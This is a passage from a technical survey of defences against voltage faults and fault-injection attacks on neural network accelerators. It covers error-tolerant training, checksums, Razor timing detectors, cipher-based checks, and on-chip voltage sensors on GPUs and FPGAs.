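Wan and colleagues adapted random bit error training to a network that steers a drone around obstacles. The network estimates the future reward of each of 25 possible actions, and a second, more slowly changing copy supplies its training targets. Both copies receive bit errors. In simulated flights, ordinary training gave a success rate of 88.4% without errors and 33% at p = 1%. Training with bit errors gave 88.8% and 74.8%, so the method helps outside image classification too.

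The success rate does not measure all the damage, since a drone can still reach its goal by a longer route. At p = 1.11%, the average flight grew from 14.9 to 19.5 metres, and the energy per flight was 6% higher than at normal voltage, although the processor used only a quarter of its usual energy. The most energy-efficient setting was much milder, at p = 0.025%.

Wan and colleagues first trained a network on random errors, then continued training it on the low-voltage device itself, with that device's faulty cells. At 70% of the lowest error-free voltage, this raised the drone's success rate from 63.8% to 84.8%. The extra training used about 2,700 joules of computing energy. It saved about 10 joules per flight compared with running the general network at 77%, the better voltage for that network. The drone would need about 260 flights to save as much energy as the training used, and more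 if the energy for the training flights is included.

Language models tolerate far fewer errors. In the robot system of Xie and colleagues, a language model plans the task and a smaller network controls the movements. The controller's success rate began to drop at a bit error rate of about one in 10,000, but the planner's fell sharply at about one in 50 million. These errors are in the results of matrix multiplications, so the rates are not directly comparable with p for stored weights. Part of the difference arises because the controller chooses a new action at every step and can correct an earlier mistake, while one misleading instruction from the planner can spoil hundreds of steps.

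A bit flip can do more damage in some number formats than in others. *RangeGuard* (2026) flipped random bits in the weights and activations of an image network and several language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit floating-point format. If the highest exponent bit of the weight 0.5 flips, the weight becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸, whereas a flip in an 8-bit integer changes the value by at most about half the format's range. In one test at a low error rate, accuracy fell to nearly that of random guessing in 10 of 100 trials. Averaging over the trials would understate this risk, because the model still worked in most of them.

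Xie and colleagues reject retraining the planner because of the resources it requires, and instead transform its existing weights. Language models produce a few activations that are much larger than the rest, which makes the normalisation that follows sensitive to errors. Multiplying by a suitable matrix, called a rotation, spreads a large value over many positions. For example, it can turn (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), which has the same magnitude. The designer builds the rotation into one layer's weights and its inverse into the next, so the model's output stays the same and inference takes no longer.

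Rotation, like clipping, prevents any single number from contributing too much to the result. It also makes legitimate values smaller, so the circuit that zeroes impossible sums can use a tighter limit. In simulation, these two measures and a scheme that varies the controller's voltage saved an average of 40.6% of the computing energy without reducing task quality. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) proposes another training-free defence, this one against chosen bit flips in language models.

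The older gains from error-tolerant training therefore extend to small control networks, at least in simulation. Whether they extend to language models is still an open question, because the recent defences for those models avoid retraining.

### Tolerance under a voltage attack

The error rate rises steeply as the voltage falls, which helps an attacker who can lower the voltage. In the drone experiments, bit error training achieved about the same success rate at p = 0.1% as ordinary training at p = 0.01%. On the measured curve, this tenfold difference in error rate corresponds to a voltage difference of only about 3% of the lowest error-free voltage. The extra margin is useful to a designer who controls the voltage, but an attacker can cancel it by lowering the voltage slightly further.

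Wan and colleagues lower the clock frequency together with the voltage, which gives the arithmetic logic more time to finish. During an attack, the clock speed usually stays the same, so timing faults in the arithmetic may appear along with the memory errors or before them.

Training with bit flips in the weights carries over poorly to bit flips in the activations. Stutz and colleagues tested this by flipping bits in stored activations, which is closer to a timing fault than flipping bits in weights, though still a memory error. A network trained with flips in its weights had an error of 6.36% at p = 1% in the weights, but 19.83% at p = 0.5% in the activations. Training with flips in the activations alone reduced the 19.83% to 10.16%. Training with flips in the weights, activations and input images together raised the error without any faults from 4.62% to 9.16%.

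The random model also leaves out the tendency of timing faults to hit high bits. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) injected 500 faults at each bit position tested in language models running on graphics processors. Flips in the 13 lowest bits silently corrupted the result in fewer than 1% of runs, and the two highest bits were the most sensitive. A network that tolerates a given error rate under the random model could therefore fail if the same number of errors fell on the high bits.

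Training with independent errors also does not prepare a network for the bursts of errors that a glitch can cause. A designer could include such bursts in training, but would have to know their shape in advance.

Finally, a tolerant network doesn't detect attacks. If it absorbs the errors, nobody learns that the voltage dropped, and if it fails, its wrong answer looks like any other. An attacker can therefore keep trying unnoticed. A checksum test would reveal the attempts, but recomputing after every harmless error would lose the time and energy that tolerance was meant to save, so the system would have to log those errors without recomputing.

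## Measurements on physical chips

When researchers test a defence on a physical chip, they set only the voltage and the circuit determines which bits are wrong, whereas in a simulation they choose those bits themselves. Most tests of defences on physical chips come from work on undervolting.

### Checksums on an undervolted graphics card

Rinkinen and colleagues ran the image classifier VGG-16 on an AMD RX 5600 XT, a consumer graphics card, with checksum tests on the linear layers and duplication on the nonlinear ones. After each inference, the computer's main processor compared the checksums and the duplicated results. If everything matched, it accepted the answer. Otherwise, it adjusted the card's voltage or clock frequency and repeated the inference.

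To find the limits, the team held the clock frequency constant and lowered the voltage until the first error appeared, then kept lowering it until the card crashed.

| Clock frequency | Point of first failure | Power at normal voltage | Power at first failure | Reported energy saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,820 MHz | 850 mV | 141 W | 116 W | 18% |
| 1,780 MHz | 835 mV | 142 W | 110 W | 21% |
| 1,680 MHz | 800 mV | 137 W | 107 W | 25% |

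The last saving may be slightly too high, since the power readings in that row differ by only 22%. The middle row agrees well with theory. The first errors appeared 13% below the card's normal voltage of 960 mV at 1,780 MHz. If power grows with the square of the voltage, that drop should reduce power by 24%, and the readings fell by 23%.

The checks made inference about 3.5% slower. At the fastest clock, an unchecked inference at normal voltage used about 24.2 joules and a checked one at 850 mV used 20.7, a net saving of about 15%. On the small LeNet, the overhead was 7%.

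LeNet's first errors appeared at 812 mV, 23 mV lower than VGG-16's on the same card at the same clock speed. LeNet used about a fifth as much power, so less voltage was probably lost in the wiring. It also does far less arithmetic, so a rare error has fewer chances to occur. Either way, the voltage at which errors first appear in one network does not hold for another.

Errors appeared well before accuracy fell or the card crashed. Just below the point of first failure, a few hundred errors did not change VGG-16's accuracy. The linear layers failed before the nonlinear ones, which the team attributes to the longer signal paths in multipliers. The control logic failed long after the arithmetic. This order suits a checksum test because the first errors occur where the test can detect them. The order may not hold on other hardware. In Boutros and colleagues' Stratix 10 experiment, the control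 logic failed at a clock frequency only about 2% above the one at which accuracy began to fall.

In tests of single operations, the checksums detected close to 100% of errors, a far higher share than on the faulty production machines that Ma and colleagues examined. The difference may arise because many errors on those machines were tiny, whereas late carries tend to cause large ones. Xie and colleagues say this pattern agrees with earlier measurements on chips. Rinkinen and colleagues could not have made their test much more sensitive, because a slightly tighter threshold would have raised false alarms constantly, even at normal voltage.

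### Undervolted FPGAs

Salami and colleagues lowered the voltage of three identical Xilinx ZCU102 boards from the rated 850 mV while each ran five image classifiers. On average, accuracy was unaffected down to 570 mV, 33% below the rated voltage, and the boards stopped responding at 540 mV. Running at 570 mV raised operations per watt to 2.6 times the normal value. Lowering the voltage to 540 mV added another 43%, but by then the classifiers were no more accurate than chance.

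The 33% margin is not directly comparable with the graphics card's 13%, because Salami and colleagues looked for the first loss of accuracy, while Rinkinen and colleagues looked for the first wrong result. Some arithmetic errors may therefore have appeared above 570 mV without affecting the answers.

The lowest safe voltage varied by 31 mV between the three boards of the same model, about as much as the 30 mV range between lost accuracy and a crash. A voltage that is harmless on one board could therefore ruin the results on another or crash it. Any defence that relies on a voltage threshold needs to be calibrated for each chip.

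ResNet and Inception, which have many parameters, lost accuracy sooner than smaller networks. Storing numbers with fewer bits and pruning, which removes unimportant weights, both made the errors more harmful. The pruned version of VGGNet crashed at 555 mV, compared with 540 mV for the unpruned version. Designers often compress networks in these ways to fit them onto small accelerators, which makes the networks less tolerant of voltage faults.

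At the same voltage, boards made fewer errors and had higher accuracy at 52 °C than at 34 °C, because circuits in modern chips at low voltage speed up as the temperature rises. A device that passes a test when warm could therefore fail when cold.

Slowing the clock from 333 to 200 MHz also prevented the loss of accuracy at 540 mV, but it reduced throughput by 30%. This works for a steady low voltage because the controller can slow the clock before the computation starts.

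### Detecting late signals in the circuit

Checksums reveal a timing fault only after the layer has finished. Razor, a technique introduced for processors in 2003, detects the late signal directly. The designer adds a second storage cell at the end of a slow path, where it samples the same signal slightly later than the main flip-flop. If the signal arrives on time, both cells store the same value. If it arrives after the main clock edge but before the later sample, the two values differ and the circuit raises an error flag. A processor then repeats the affected instructions.

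The detector catches only signals that arrive between its two samples. In the earlier example, with a 2.0 ns clock period and a 1.75 ns path, if the second sample follows the first by 0.3 ns, the detector catches signals that arrive between 2.0 and 2.3 ns, or slowdowns of 14% to 31%. With the simple delay formula and the same illustrative voltages, this corresponds to voltage drops of about 6% to 12%. In a deeper drop, both cells may store the old value, so the detector misses the late signal. Detectors on shorter paths may still raise the flag, because their signals are less late.

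A wider window forces designers to add delay to the fastest paths, so that the next value does not arrive before the second cell has sampled the current one. *Trident*, by Bal, Roy and Chakraborty, shows that conventional timing-error methods deal poorly with signals that arrive too early. Manufacturing variation can cause this fault when the supply voltage is close to the transistors' threshold.

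In *DNN Engine*, Whatmough, Lee and colleagues (2018) measured Razor detection on an accelerator made in a 28-nanometre process. They put detectors on the two slowest stages, which load the weights from on-chip memory and do the multiplications and additions. Fewer than 11% of the chip's flip-flops needed a detector. Each of these had an area overhead of 3.24×, which an optimised cell could reduce to 13.6%. Paths without a detector relied on an extra timing margin of 30%.

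At 667 MHz, the chip recorded its first late signals at 0.77 V, 14% below its normal 0.9 V, where it used 30% less power. The network remained 98.36% accurate on handwritten digits down to 0.715 V. It tolerated late bits in more than one word out of ten.

The chip achieves this without repeating any computation. When a bit of a weight arrives late, the circuit sets that bit to zero, which makes the weight smaller. The chip also stores each weight as a separate sign and magnitude. In the usual signed form, going from 3 (00000011) to −3 (11111101) changes seven bits, but with a separate sign it changes only one. This reduces errors because a bit that does not change cannot arrive late. Errors in the running sum are harder to tolerate because they persist, so a late sum may borrow time from the next clock cycle.

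With error-tolerant training alone, an attack goes unnoticed if the network still gives the correct answer. This combination leaves evidence of the low voltage, because counters on the chip record every timing violation that the detectors find.

Late computations are harder to repeat in larger accelerators. If each unit in a 128 × 128 grid produces a late signal in one clock cycle out of 100,000, at least one of the 16,384 units is late in about 15% of cycles. The delays add up quickly if the whole grid has to wait for every repetition. *ThUnderVolt* (2018) argues that detection followed by re-execution therefore allows only limited voltage reductions in fast accelerators, and proposes a different recovery method called TE-Drop. *The Quest for Reliable AI Accelerators* (2026) still lists poor scaling to large accelerators as a problem with classical protection methods such as Razor.

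The amount of extra hardware depends heavily on the implementation. *Towards Power Efficient DNN Accelerator Design on Reconfigurable Platform* (2021) describes a version for FPGAs in which every multiply-add unit computes its result on both the main clock and the delayed one. This doubles the number of multipliers and adders, so it needs about as much hardware as duplicating the arithmetic.

Designers can save area by leaving some slow paths without a detector, but they then miss some errors. *EFFORT* (Gundi, Shabanian and colleagues, 2021) proposes an accelerator that runs close to the threshold voltage. It reports up to 2.5 times the performance of a leading alternative, with an average accuracy drop of 4% on six of eight benchmarks. Rinkinen and colleagues, who cite an earlier version with a 2% drop, attribute the loss to the slow paths without detectors. They also point out that designers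 must add such detectors before manufacture, whereas their own checksums run on cards already in use.

### Training around one chip's faulty memory

Razor does not help with memory cells that lose their contents. In *MATIC*, Kim, Howe and colleagues (2017) built a small 65-nanometre accelerator with 9 kB of weight memory and trained networks to work around its faulty cells. Stutz and colleagues later used simulation to examine how sensitive this method is to voltage changes.

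The two halves of a memory cell never match perfectly, so each cell has a preferred value, either 0 or 1. This makes no difference at normal voltage, but at low voltage, reading a cell that holds the other value can flip it to the preferred one, and it then stays flipped. The same cells fail in the same way each time, which made it possible to map them.

The researchers wrote to and read from every memory address at low voltage and recorded which bits failed and in which direction. During training, they applied these faults to the weights before each forward pass, so that the rest of the network learned to compensate. The table compares the on-chip error of networks trained with and without these faults. Error is the share of wrong answers, except in the last two tasks, where it is the mean squared error.

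| Task | 0.90 V | 0.50 V, ordinary | 0.50 V, MATIC | 0.46 V, ordinary | 0.46 V, MATIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 9.4% | 70.7% | 13.0% | 84.0% | 15.6% |
| Face detection | 12.5% | 33.6% | 15.6% | 47.7% | 15.8% |
| Robot-arm positions | 0.032 | 0.169 | 0.040 | 0.245 | 0.050 |
| Option pricing | 0.021 | 0.094 | 0.023 | 0.094 | 0.026 |

At 0.50 V, 28% of the memory cells failed, far more than the few per cent of wrong bits in most simulations of error-tolerant training. A failing cell causes no error when the weight's bit matches the value the cell tends to take, and training can exploit this because every faulty cell is known in advance.

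The energy savings depend on the clock speed. With one supply for logic and memory, the chip could run at 0.55 V instead of 0.9 V and cut its energy per cycle by a factor of 3.3, but only at 17.8 MHz. At its full speed of 250 MHz, only the memory voltage could come down, to 0.65 V, which cut the chip's energy use by a factor of 1.4.

To keep the voltage at the right level, the chip monitors, in each weight memory, eight cells on the verge of failing, which Kim and colleagues call canaries. Between inferences, a controller lowers the voltage in steps until a canary flips, then raises it by one step and restores the canaries. In a climate chamber, this kept the chip working from −15 °C to 90 °C, with higher voltages in the cold.

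The canaries might also reveal a glitch, since a flipped cell stays flipped until the next check, but only if the accelerator read a canary while the voltage was low. The control routine restores only the canaries, so any other weights that the glitch had flipped would remain wrong until the system reloaded them. Rinkinen and colleagues note that MATIC does not check its results for errors, so its accuracy is not guaranteed once the real faults differ from the map.

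Other memory protections do not need retraining. *VolTune* (2026) cites experiments showing that the error-correcting code built into FPGA memory can correct over 90% of the faults caused by undervolting. The remaining faults can still reduce accuracy. In *Shift-and-Safe*, Toca-Díaz, Gran Tejero and Valero (2024) simulated networks using maps of faulty cells from a real FPGA whose lowest safe voltage was 0.6 V. At 0.57 V, accuracy fell by nearly 20% even with a standard error-correcting code.

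Their own method uses the fact that most activations are small, so the highest bits after the sign are nearly always zero. Before writing a value to a word with a faulty low-order cell, the accelerator shifts it two places to the left. Shifting it back after reading reduces an error in the stored word to a quarter of its size. In their example, a faulty cell turns −3.75 into −2.75 without the shift but into −3.5 with it. The accelerator copies values with more serious faults to unused parts of the memory. Accuracy held up with almost a quarter of the activations faulty, but that result was extrapolated because the real FPGA stops working below 0.54 V.

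### Undervolting as a defence

Majumdar, Samavatian and colleagues (2021), in *Using Undervolting as an on-Device Defense Against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks*, propose deliberately causing voltage faults to detect adversarial inputs, which are more sensitive to small computing errors than ordinary inputs are. The system classifies each input once at normal voltage and once at reduced voltage, and treats a difference between the two results as a sign of manipulation. It detected an average of 77% of adversarial inputs on one network and 90% on another, using about 70% more energy than a single run at normal voltage.

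Those rates come from simulated errors. The team tried undervolting a real FPGA, but its processor often crashed because it shared a supply line with the accelerator, so they injected bit flips into the multiply-add units instead. *Faults That Fortify* (2026) explores a similar idea on graphics processors and warns that strong undervolting makes the computation unstable. The defence also needs precise voltage control, which a voltage attack takes away.

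### An accelerator with cipher-based checks

Maji, Lee and colleagues at MIT and Northeastern University built an accelerator specifically to detect attacks. *An Energy-Efficient Neural Network Accelerator with Improved Protections Against Fault-Attacks* describes the 28-nanometre chip, which has 16 processing units. The paper's example is a smart card that recognises its owner's thumbprint. An attacker could corrupt the network's weights on their way from external memory to the chip, corrupt the thumbprint data, or disturb the computation itself.

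Parity is the first protection for weights and inputs. Before deployment, the designer sets the lowest bit of each 8-bit weight so that the number of ones is even. For example, the weight 2 is 00000010, which has a single one, so its lowest bit becomes 1 and the weight becomes 3. These small changes have almost no effect on accuracy, and the check bits need no extra memory.

Parity alone would miss any even number of flipped bits. The chip therefore also uses encryption, with a lightweight cipher called Craft. The designer arranges the weights in groups of 64 and encrypts all the bits in the same position together: the 64 lowest bits, the 64 second-lowest bits and so on. If an attacker changes even one encrypted bit, decryption scrambles that bit position across the whole group. Each weight then has a one-in-two chance of passing the parity check, so the chance that all 64 pass is

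0.5⁶⁴ ≈ 5 × 10⁻²⁰

The cipher also encrypts data differently for each memory address. In principle, this should stop an attack like Deep-Dup, which repeats a packet of weights, because decrypting the repeated packet with the wrong address would turn it into random bits. The team did not test this.

The chip uses the cipher as a sensor to detect errors in the computation. The cipher runs alongside the neural network, and a small circuit continuously checks the cipher's internal state against separate parity bits. A disturbance strong enough to cause errors in the network's arithmetic will probably cause errors in the cipher too, and the circuit raises an alarm if the state and parity bits don't match. The chip can then repeat the operation or request the data again, and it alerts the user if errors continue.

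Maji and colleagues attacked the chip with electromagnetic pulses, 100,000 times each against the weights, the inputs and the computation. The chip detected every attempt, so the true miss rate for attacks of the same kind is probably below three in 100,000. The protection added only 5.9% to the chip's area but 37% to its energy use, which rose from 1.37 to 1.88 picojoules per multiply-add. The energy increase is large compared with the 1% to 4% overhead that Rinkinen and colleagues report for their checks, but those checks do not protect the weights and inputs with encryption.

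The perfect score is less conclusive for the computation than for the weights, because the sensor doesn't check the results. The design relies on any fault in the arithmetic also affecting the cipher. The team found the chip's most vulnerable spot with the protections off, then attacked the same spot with them on. An attacker who knew about the sensor would instead look for a spot where a pulse disturbs a multiplier but not the cipher. The team also gives no false-alarm rate.

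Their first paper leaves out voltage attacks on the grounds that these require direct access to the hardware. That is reasonable for a smart card but not for a shared FPGA, or for a graphics card whose driver the attacker controls. A later article on the chip, *An Energy-efficient Neural Network Accelerator With Improved Resilience Against Fault Attacks*, also covers clock glitches. These are closer to voltage glitches than the threats in the first paper are, because shortening the clock period violates the same timing condition as slowing the signals by lowering the voltage.

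A voltage drop would affect both the cipher and the arithmetic, which favours this kind of sensor. But the sensor gives a warning only if the cipher fails no later than the multipliers. If the cipher's paths are shorter, a moderate drop could corrupt the network's sums while the cipher still worked. Gradually lowering the chip's voltage would show which part fails first.

### From steady undervolting to short glitches

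Some of the results for steady undervolting should also hold for glitches. The timing condition is the same, so the long paths through multipliers should still tend to fail before shorter ones. The results for checksum tests should apply best, because these tests compare numbers regardless of how long the voltage was low. On the graphics card, an inference at 1,780 MHz takes 181 milliseconds, or more than 300 million clock cycles. A glitch of a few cycles would be over long before the main processor compared the checksums, so the repeated inference would be correct unless the attacker caused another glitch.

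The early warning is much less likely to carry over to glitches. The voltage fell slowly in these experiments, so the first errors appeared while there was still time to react. A glitch can skip this stage. In the earlier example, a sudden increase of 5 amperes lowered the voltage by 50 mV within a nanosecond, more than the 30 mV between the lowest safe voltage and a crash on the ZCU102. The crash voltage may not apply to glitches either. A chip that stops working after a long period at 540 mV might keep working through a few nanoseconds below that level, with more errors than any steady test could produce.

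The location of the errors also changes, because a glitch affects whatever the chip is doing at the time. MATIC and Shift-and-Safe need faults that stay in the same cells, and Toca-Díaz and colleagues explicitly exclude transient faults from voltage noise. An attacker can also choose when to cause the glitch, so the accuracy figures in these studies are likely to be too optimistic for a targeted attack.

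In *A wide dynamic range sparse FC-DNN processor with multi-cycle banked SRAM read*, Lee, Whatmough and colleagues (2018) describe a 16-nanometre accelerator that uses Razor's error signals to adjust the clock quickly when the supply voltage fluctuates, and to find a suitable voltage and frequency without calibration. They designed it for ordinary supply noise, not for an attacker. Because the clock responds to timing errors, at least one signal must arrive late before the chip can slow down. A sensor that measured the voltage directly could react sooner.

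## On-chip voltage sensors

A delay sensor sends a test signal along a separate path and records how far the signal travels in a fixed time. The signal slows down as the supply voltage falls, so the distance indirectly measures the voltage. Razor-style detectors sit on the accelerator's slow paths and can react only when a signal there is late. A delay sensor does not depend on the accelerator's data, and its designer can make the test path slow enough to fail before the accelerator's paths do.

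### How a sensor turns voltage into a number

The simplest sensor is a ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates whose output keeps switching between 0 and 1. A counter records how many cycles the loop completes in a fixed time. If the loop completes 500 million cycles a second, the count after one microsecond is 500, and a 1% slowdown lowers it to 495. After 10 ns the count is 5, and the same slowdown doesn't change it. The counter therefore needs a long measuring time, but over that time a short glitch barely changes the count. A 10% voltage drop slows the simple gate in the earlier formula by about 24%, but if the drop lasts only 10 ns, the one-microsecond count falls by about one.

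*RDS* (Spielmann, Glamočanin and Stojilović, 2023) compares sensor designs for FPGAs and describes ring oscillators as small and easy to use but suitable only for slow voltage changes. Some cloud providers also reject customers' designs that contain them, though a provider could still build them into the shell, the part of the FPGA it controls.

A time-to-digital converter takes a snapshot instead of counting cycles. A clock edge passes through an initial delay and then along a chain of small delay elements, each with its own flip-flop. At a set moment, all the flip-flops record whether the edge has reached them. The reading is the number that it has reached:

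reading = (time until the snapshot − initial delay) / delay per element

If the snapshot comes after 2 ns, the initial delay is 1 ns and each element takes 20 ps, the reading is 50. A 5% voltage drop lengthens every delay by about 11%, so the initial delay becomes 1.11 ns, each element takes 22.2 ps, and the reading falls to 40. A 10% drop lowers it to 30. The sensor can produce a new reading every clock cycle, which was every 5 ns in the experiments of Spielmann and colleagues.

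This works only if the edge is somewhere on the chain when the flip-flops sample it. Otherwise they all hold the same value, and further changes in that direction have no effect. Calibration adjusts the initial delay until the edge lands near the middle. On an FPGA, the chain usually uses the fast carry logic intended for adders, which restricts it to a single column of the chip.

Spielmann and colleagues' own design, the routing delay sensor, sends the edge to 128 flip-flops in parallel over the FPGA's ordinary wiring instead of along a chain. The reading is again the number of flip-flops the edge reaches in time. If many of the wires have nearly the same delay, a small drop in voltage makes many flip-flops miss the edge at once. During one run of an encryption circuit on the same chip, the reading varied by 37, compared with 8 for a time-to-digital converter. Calibration sets the initial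 delay so that the edge only just reaches nearly all the flip-flops at normal voltage.

The drawback of the extra sensitivity is a narrower range. A deep glitch may push the reading to zero, which shows that the voltage dropped but not how far. That may be enough to detect an attack, because a voltage drop that causes computation errors is likely to be much larger than the ripple from an encryption circuit. The extra sensitivity matters more for methods that look for small changes in a network's activity.

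### Separating voltage from temperature

Heat also changes the speed of a circuit. Spielmann and colleagues heated one FPGA by about 37 °C and cooled it by about 47 °C while a routing delay sensor was running, without recalibrating the sensor. The edge stayed within range, but the signal became less useful. They judged the signal by how many recordings they needed to recover the encryption circuit's key, and after the heating, 70,000 were not enough to recover the whole key.

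Anik, Ebrahimabadi and colleagues, in *On-Chip Voltage and Temperature Digital Sensor for Security, Reliability, and Portability*, show why a single delay sensor cannot separate the effects of voltage and temperature. In their simulations, a sensor read 17 both at 1.0 V and 85 °C and at 1.2 V and 105 °C. The direction of the temperature effect also varies. Their simulated circuit slowed down when hot, whereas the undervolted FPGAs that Salami and colleagues studied made fewer errors when warm.

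The ambiguity matters mainly for steady undervolting, because a gradual fall in the reading could come from an attacker or from a warmer room. Temperature cannot change much within a few nanoseconds, so a sudden fall points to the voltage or the clock.

To estimate both voltage and temperature, Anik and colleagues use two identical delay sensors, one of which runs at a supply voltage 0.2 V lower. The two respond differently to heat and voltage, so their combined readings narrow down both. A small neural network makes the estimates from 774 bits (43 flip-flops in each sensor over nine clock cycles). The team simulated 16 sensor pairs with random manufacturing differences and tested the network on each pair after training it only on other pairs. The average errors were 0.02 V and 3.9 °C, and the worst pair had a voltage error of 0.04 V. With a separate thermometer and a simpler network, the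 average voltage error fell to 0.007 V.

An error of 0.02 V is small compared with the simulated range of 0.65 to 1.4 V, but it is two-thirds of the 0.03 V that separated the lowest safe voltage from a crash on the FPGAs that Salami and colleagues tested. The simulations also covered only steady voltages. A glitch that lasts two of the nine clock cycles would give the network a mixture of normal and abnormal readings, which it was not trained on.

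### Inferring a fault from power activity

These sensors detect voltage drops that could cause faults. Their readings may also show the effects of a fault that has already happened. A wrong weight changes the values in later layers, so different transistors switch, which slightly changes the current the chip draws and therefore the pattern of its supply voltage. The two kinds of evidence are separate because a shallow drop can leave every result correct, and a flipped bit can spoil results long after the voltage has recovered.

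*Concurrent Fault Detection for Binary Neural Network Accelerators via On-Chip Voltage Monitoring* (Meyers, Roodsari and Tahoori, 2026) tested the second approach on two FPGA boards, a PYNQ-Z2 and a ZCU104. It used three binary networks, in which every weight and activation is a single bit. Two recognised handwritten digits, one with fully connected layers and one with convolutional layers. The third was a larger convolutional network that recognised eight classes of traffic signs. Without faults, all three were between 97% and 98% accurate.

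The accelerators ran at 50 MHz, and routing delay sensors recorded the voltage at 100 MHz, or every 10 ns. For each inference, the detector divides the recording into windows of equal length and adds up the readings in each one. It compares each sum with a threshold learned for that window. Windows above their thresholds cast votes, which can carry different weights:

fault score = sum of the vote weights of all windows above their thresholds

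For example, if three windows have vote weights of 2, 1 and 4 and only the first and third are above their thresholds, the score is 6. The detector reports a fault if the score exceeds a final threshold. Vote weights are powers of two, so the hardware can shift bits instead of multiplying.

The team trained the detector on recordings of fault-free runs and of runs with between 1% and 10% of the weights flipped at random. They then tested it on new recordings with flipped weights and on stuck-at faults, which were not in the training data. To create the stuck-at faults, they added circuits between the layers that held some neuron outputs at a constant 0 or 1.

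A single recording was often not enough, so the detector combined the results of several inferences. The table shows how many inferences it needed to detect more than 99% of weight faults with no false alarms in the test. These counts are calculated from the published detection times, shown in brackets, which assume a camera that delivers 30 images a second.

| Network | Full speed, images per second | 1% of weights flipped | 5% flipped | 10% flipped |
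|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 180,137 | 43 (1.43 s) | 17 (0.57 s) | 3 (0.10 s) |
| Digits, convolutional | 7,781 | 30 (1.00 s) | 10 (0.33 s) | 7 (0.23 s) |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 6,081 | not in acceptable time | 11 (0.37 s) | 5 (0.17 s) |

Meyers and colleagues summarise this as detection in under a second. At 30 images a second, that is true except when only 1% of the weights are wrong. Missing faults at that level did little harm for the traffic signs, because they reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

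The detector also recognised stuck-at faults, using 15 to 25 inferences for the fully connected network and 3 to 5 for the smaller convolutional one. For the traffic signs, it recognised every stuck-at fault from a single inference. Convolutional layers probably make these faults easier to detect because one faulty unit affects many positions in the image. Detection did not always get easier with more faults, which the team attributes to several faults disturbing the recording in different ways.

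The detector takes up about 0.1% of the smaller FPGA's logic. The four sensors take up 3.9%, but a deployed system would need only one. One sensor and the detector add about 6% to the logic used by the convolutional network, which fills less than a fifth of that chip. The method needs no second network and no change to the accelerator.

In the study, the team kept the supply voltage normal and introduced faults by writing wrong weights into the accelerator or forcing outputs to fixed values. The results therefore show that the sensors can detect the after-effects of many wrong values, but not how the sensors respond to a voltage glitch.

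The method may work less well in an attack for two reasons. In the fully connected network, 1% of the weights is about 3,300, but Deep-Dup ruined networks by corrupting fewer than a hundred chosen transfers. Adding up readings also hides short events. If one reading in a window of 64 falls from 128 to 118, the sum changes by only 0.12%. A second circuit could check each reading from the same sensor separately to look for the glitch itself.

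### Accumulating alarms over several inferences

To illustrate how combining inferences reduces false alarms, Meyers and colleagues consider a detector that catches 95% of faulty inferences but also flags 36% of fault-free ones. It reports a fault only if at least 9 of 11 inferences raise an alarm. If the inferences are independent, the chance of this happening without a fault is

55 × 0.36⁹ × 0.64² + 11 × 0.36¹⁰ × 0.64 + 0.36¹¹ ≈ 0.26%

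The three terms are the chances of exactly 9, 10 and 11 alarms. Replacing 0.36 with 0.95 and 0.64 with 0.05 in the same sum gives a detection rate of about 98.5%. Accumulating alarms therefore makes a poor detector much better, provided the fault is present in all 11 inferences.

At 7,781 images a second, the convolutional digit network completes about 707 separate groups of 11 a second, so the remaining false-alarm rate of 0.26% means about 1.8 false alarms a second. With a camera running at 30 images a second, there would be one every two to three minutes. The team reports no false alarms in its tests, but 10,000 fault-free recordings make only about 900 separate groups of 11. Even if none of these groups raised an alarm, the true rate could be as high as 0.3%.

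Real inferences are also not fully independent. Successive inferences run at the same temperature and with the same background activity, and successive video frames look alike. A false alarm on one frame therefore makes another on the next frame more likely, so nine false alarms out of 11 are more common than the formula predicts.

A fault that lasts for a single inference will nearly always go unreported. It can contribute only one of the nine alarms needed for a report, so at least eight of the other ten inferences would have to raise false alarms. In the example, such a fault raises the chance of a report from 0.26% to only about 0.56%. Reacting to every alarm would catch the fault, but would also flag more than a third of fault-free images. Accumulating alarms therefore suits weights that stay wrong, but detecting a glitch that corrupts the sums for one image requires a sensor that detects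 the voltage drop directly.

### Finding a hostile neighbour on a shared FPGA

A single sensor can detect a voltage drop, and comparing several can indicate where the cause lies, because current flowing to a busy circuit lowers the voltage most nearby. For example, four sensors might normally read 80, 50, 64 and 60, then 60, 43, 60 and 58 during a drop. The source is probably closest to the first sensor because its reading has fallen the furthest, by 20, even though the second sensor's reading is lowest. This assumes that all four respond equally to a given drop, which calibration has to ensure.

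Boutros and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of this kind on an Intel Cyclone V, a smaller and older FPGA than the one they used. The attacker caused timing faults in simple adders as far as 42 columns from the centre of the attack circuit. The researchers also built a network of small voltage sensors to monitor how voltage varied across the chip and help stop an attack. More recently, He, Su and Yang proposed a distributed monitor for timing faults, and software to automate its design, in *Design-Agnostic Distributed Timing Fault Injection Monitor with End-to-End Design Automation* (2025).

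Spielmann and colleagues needed an average of about 26,000 recordings to recover the key with sensors in a region close to the encryption circuit, and about 67,000 with sensors in the most distant region they tested. These results support the idea that the signal weakens with distance but remains measurable across much of the chip.

A neighbour's ordinary power-saving can cause a voltage drop, as can the protected accelerator when it begins a demanding layer, so finding the source of a drop does not prove an attack. The provider can judge best because it can place sensors throughout the chip and knows which customer occupies each region. A customer can place sensors only in its own region, so it can detect a drop but is unlikely to find the source.

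### Glitch detection at the regulator

An on-chip voltage regulator can weaken a glitch injected through the power pins before it reaches the logic. *Voltage regulator assisted lightweight countermeasure against fault injection attacks* simulates this for part of an encryption circuit. The regulator has several stages that connect to the input at different times, so each passes on only part of a short glitch. A single stage prevented 5.45% of the faults, 16 stages prevented about half, and 32 stages prevented 91.82%. The additional stages increased the regulator's area by about 5%.

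A longer or stronger glitch can still get through, so the design includes a detector with two comparators, which react when the voltage rises above or falls below its permitted range. The circuit then mixes a random number into the encryption, so the output does not help the attacker find the key.

Responding to a glitch with a random output would not suit most neural networks. An attacker who glitches an image classifier usually wants a wrong answer, and a random output is likely to be wrong, so the accelerator would have to withhold its answer instead. Random outputs are better suited to ciphers, where the attacker usually wants information that a random output doesn't provide. They might also help against an attacker who wants to copy the model, as in BarkBeetle.

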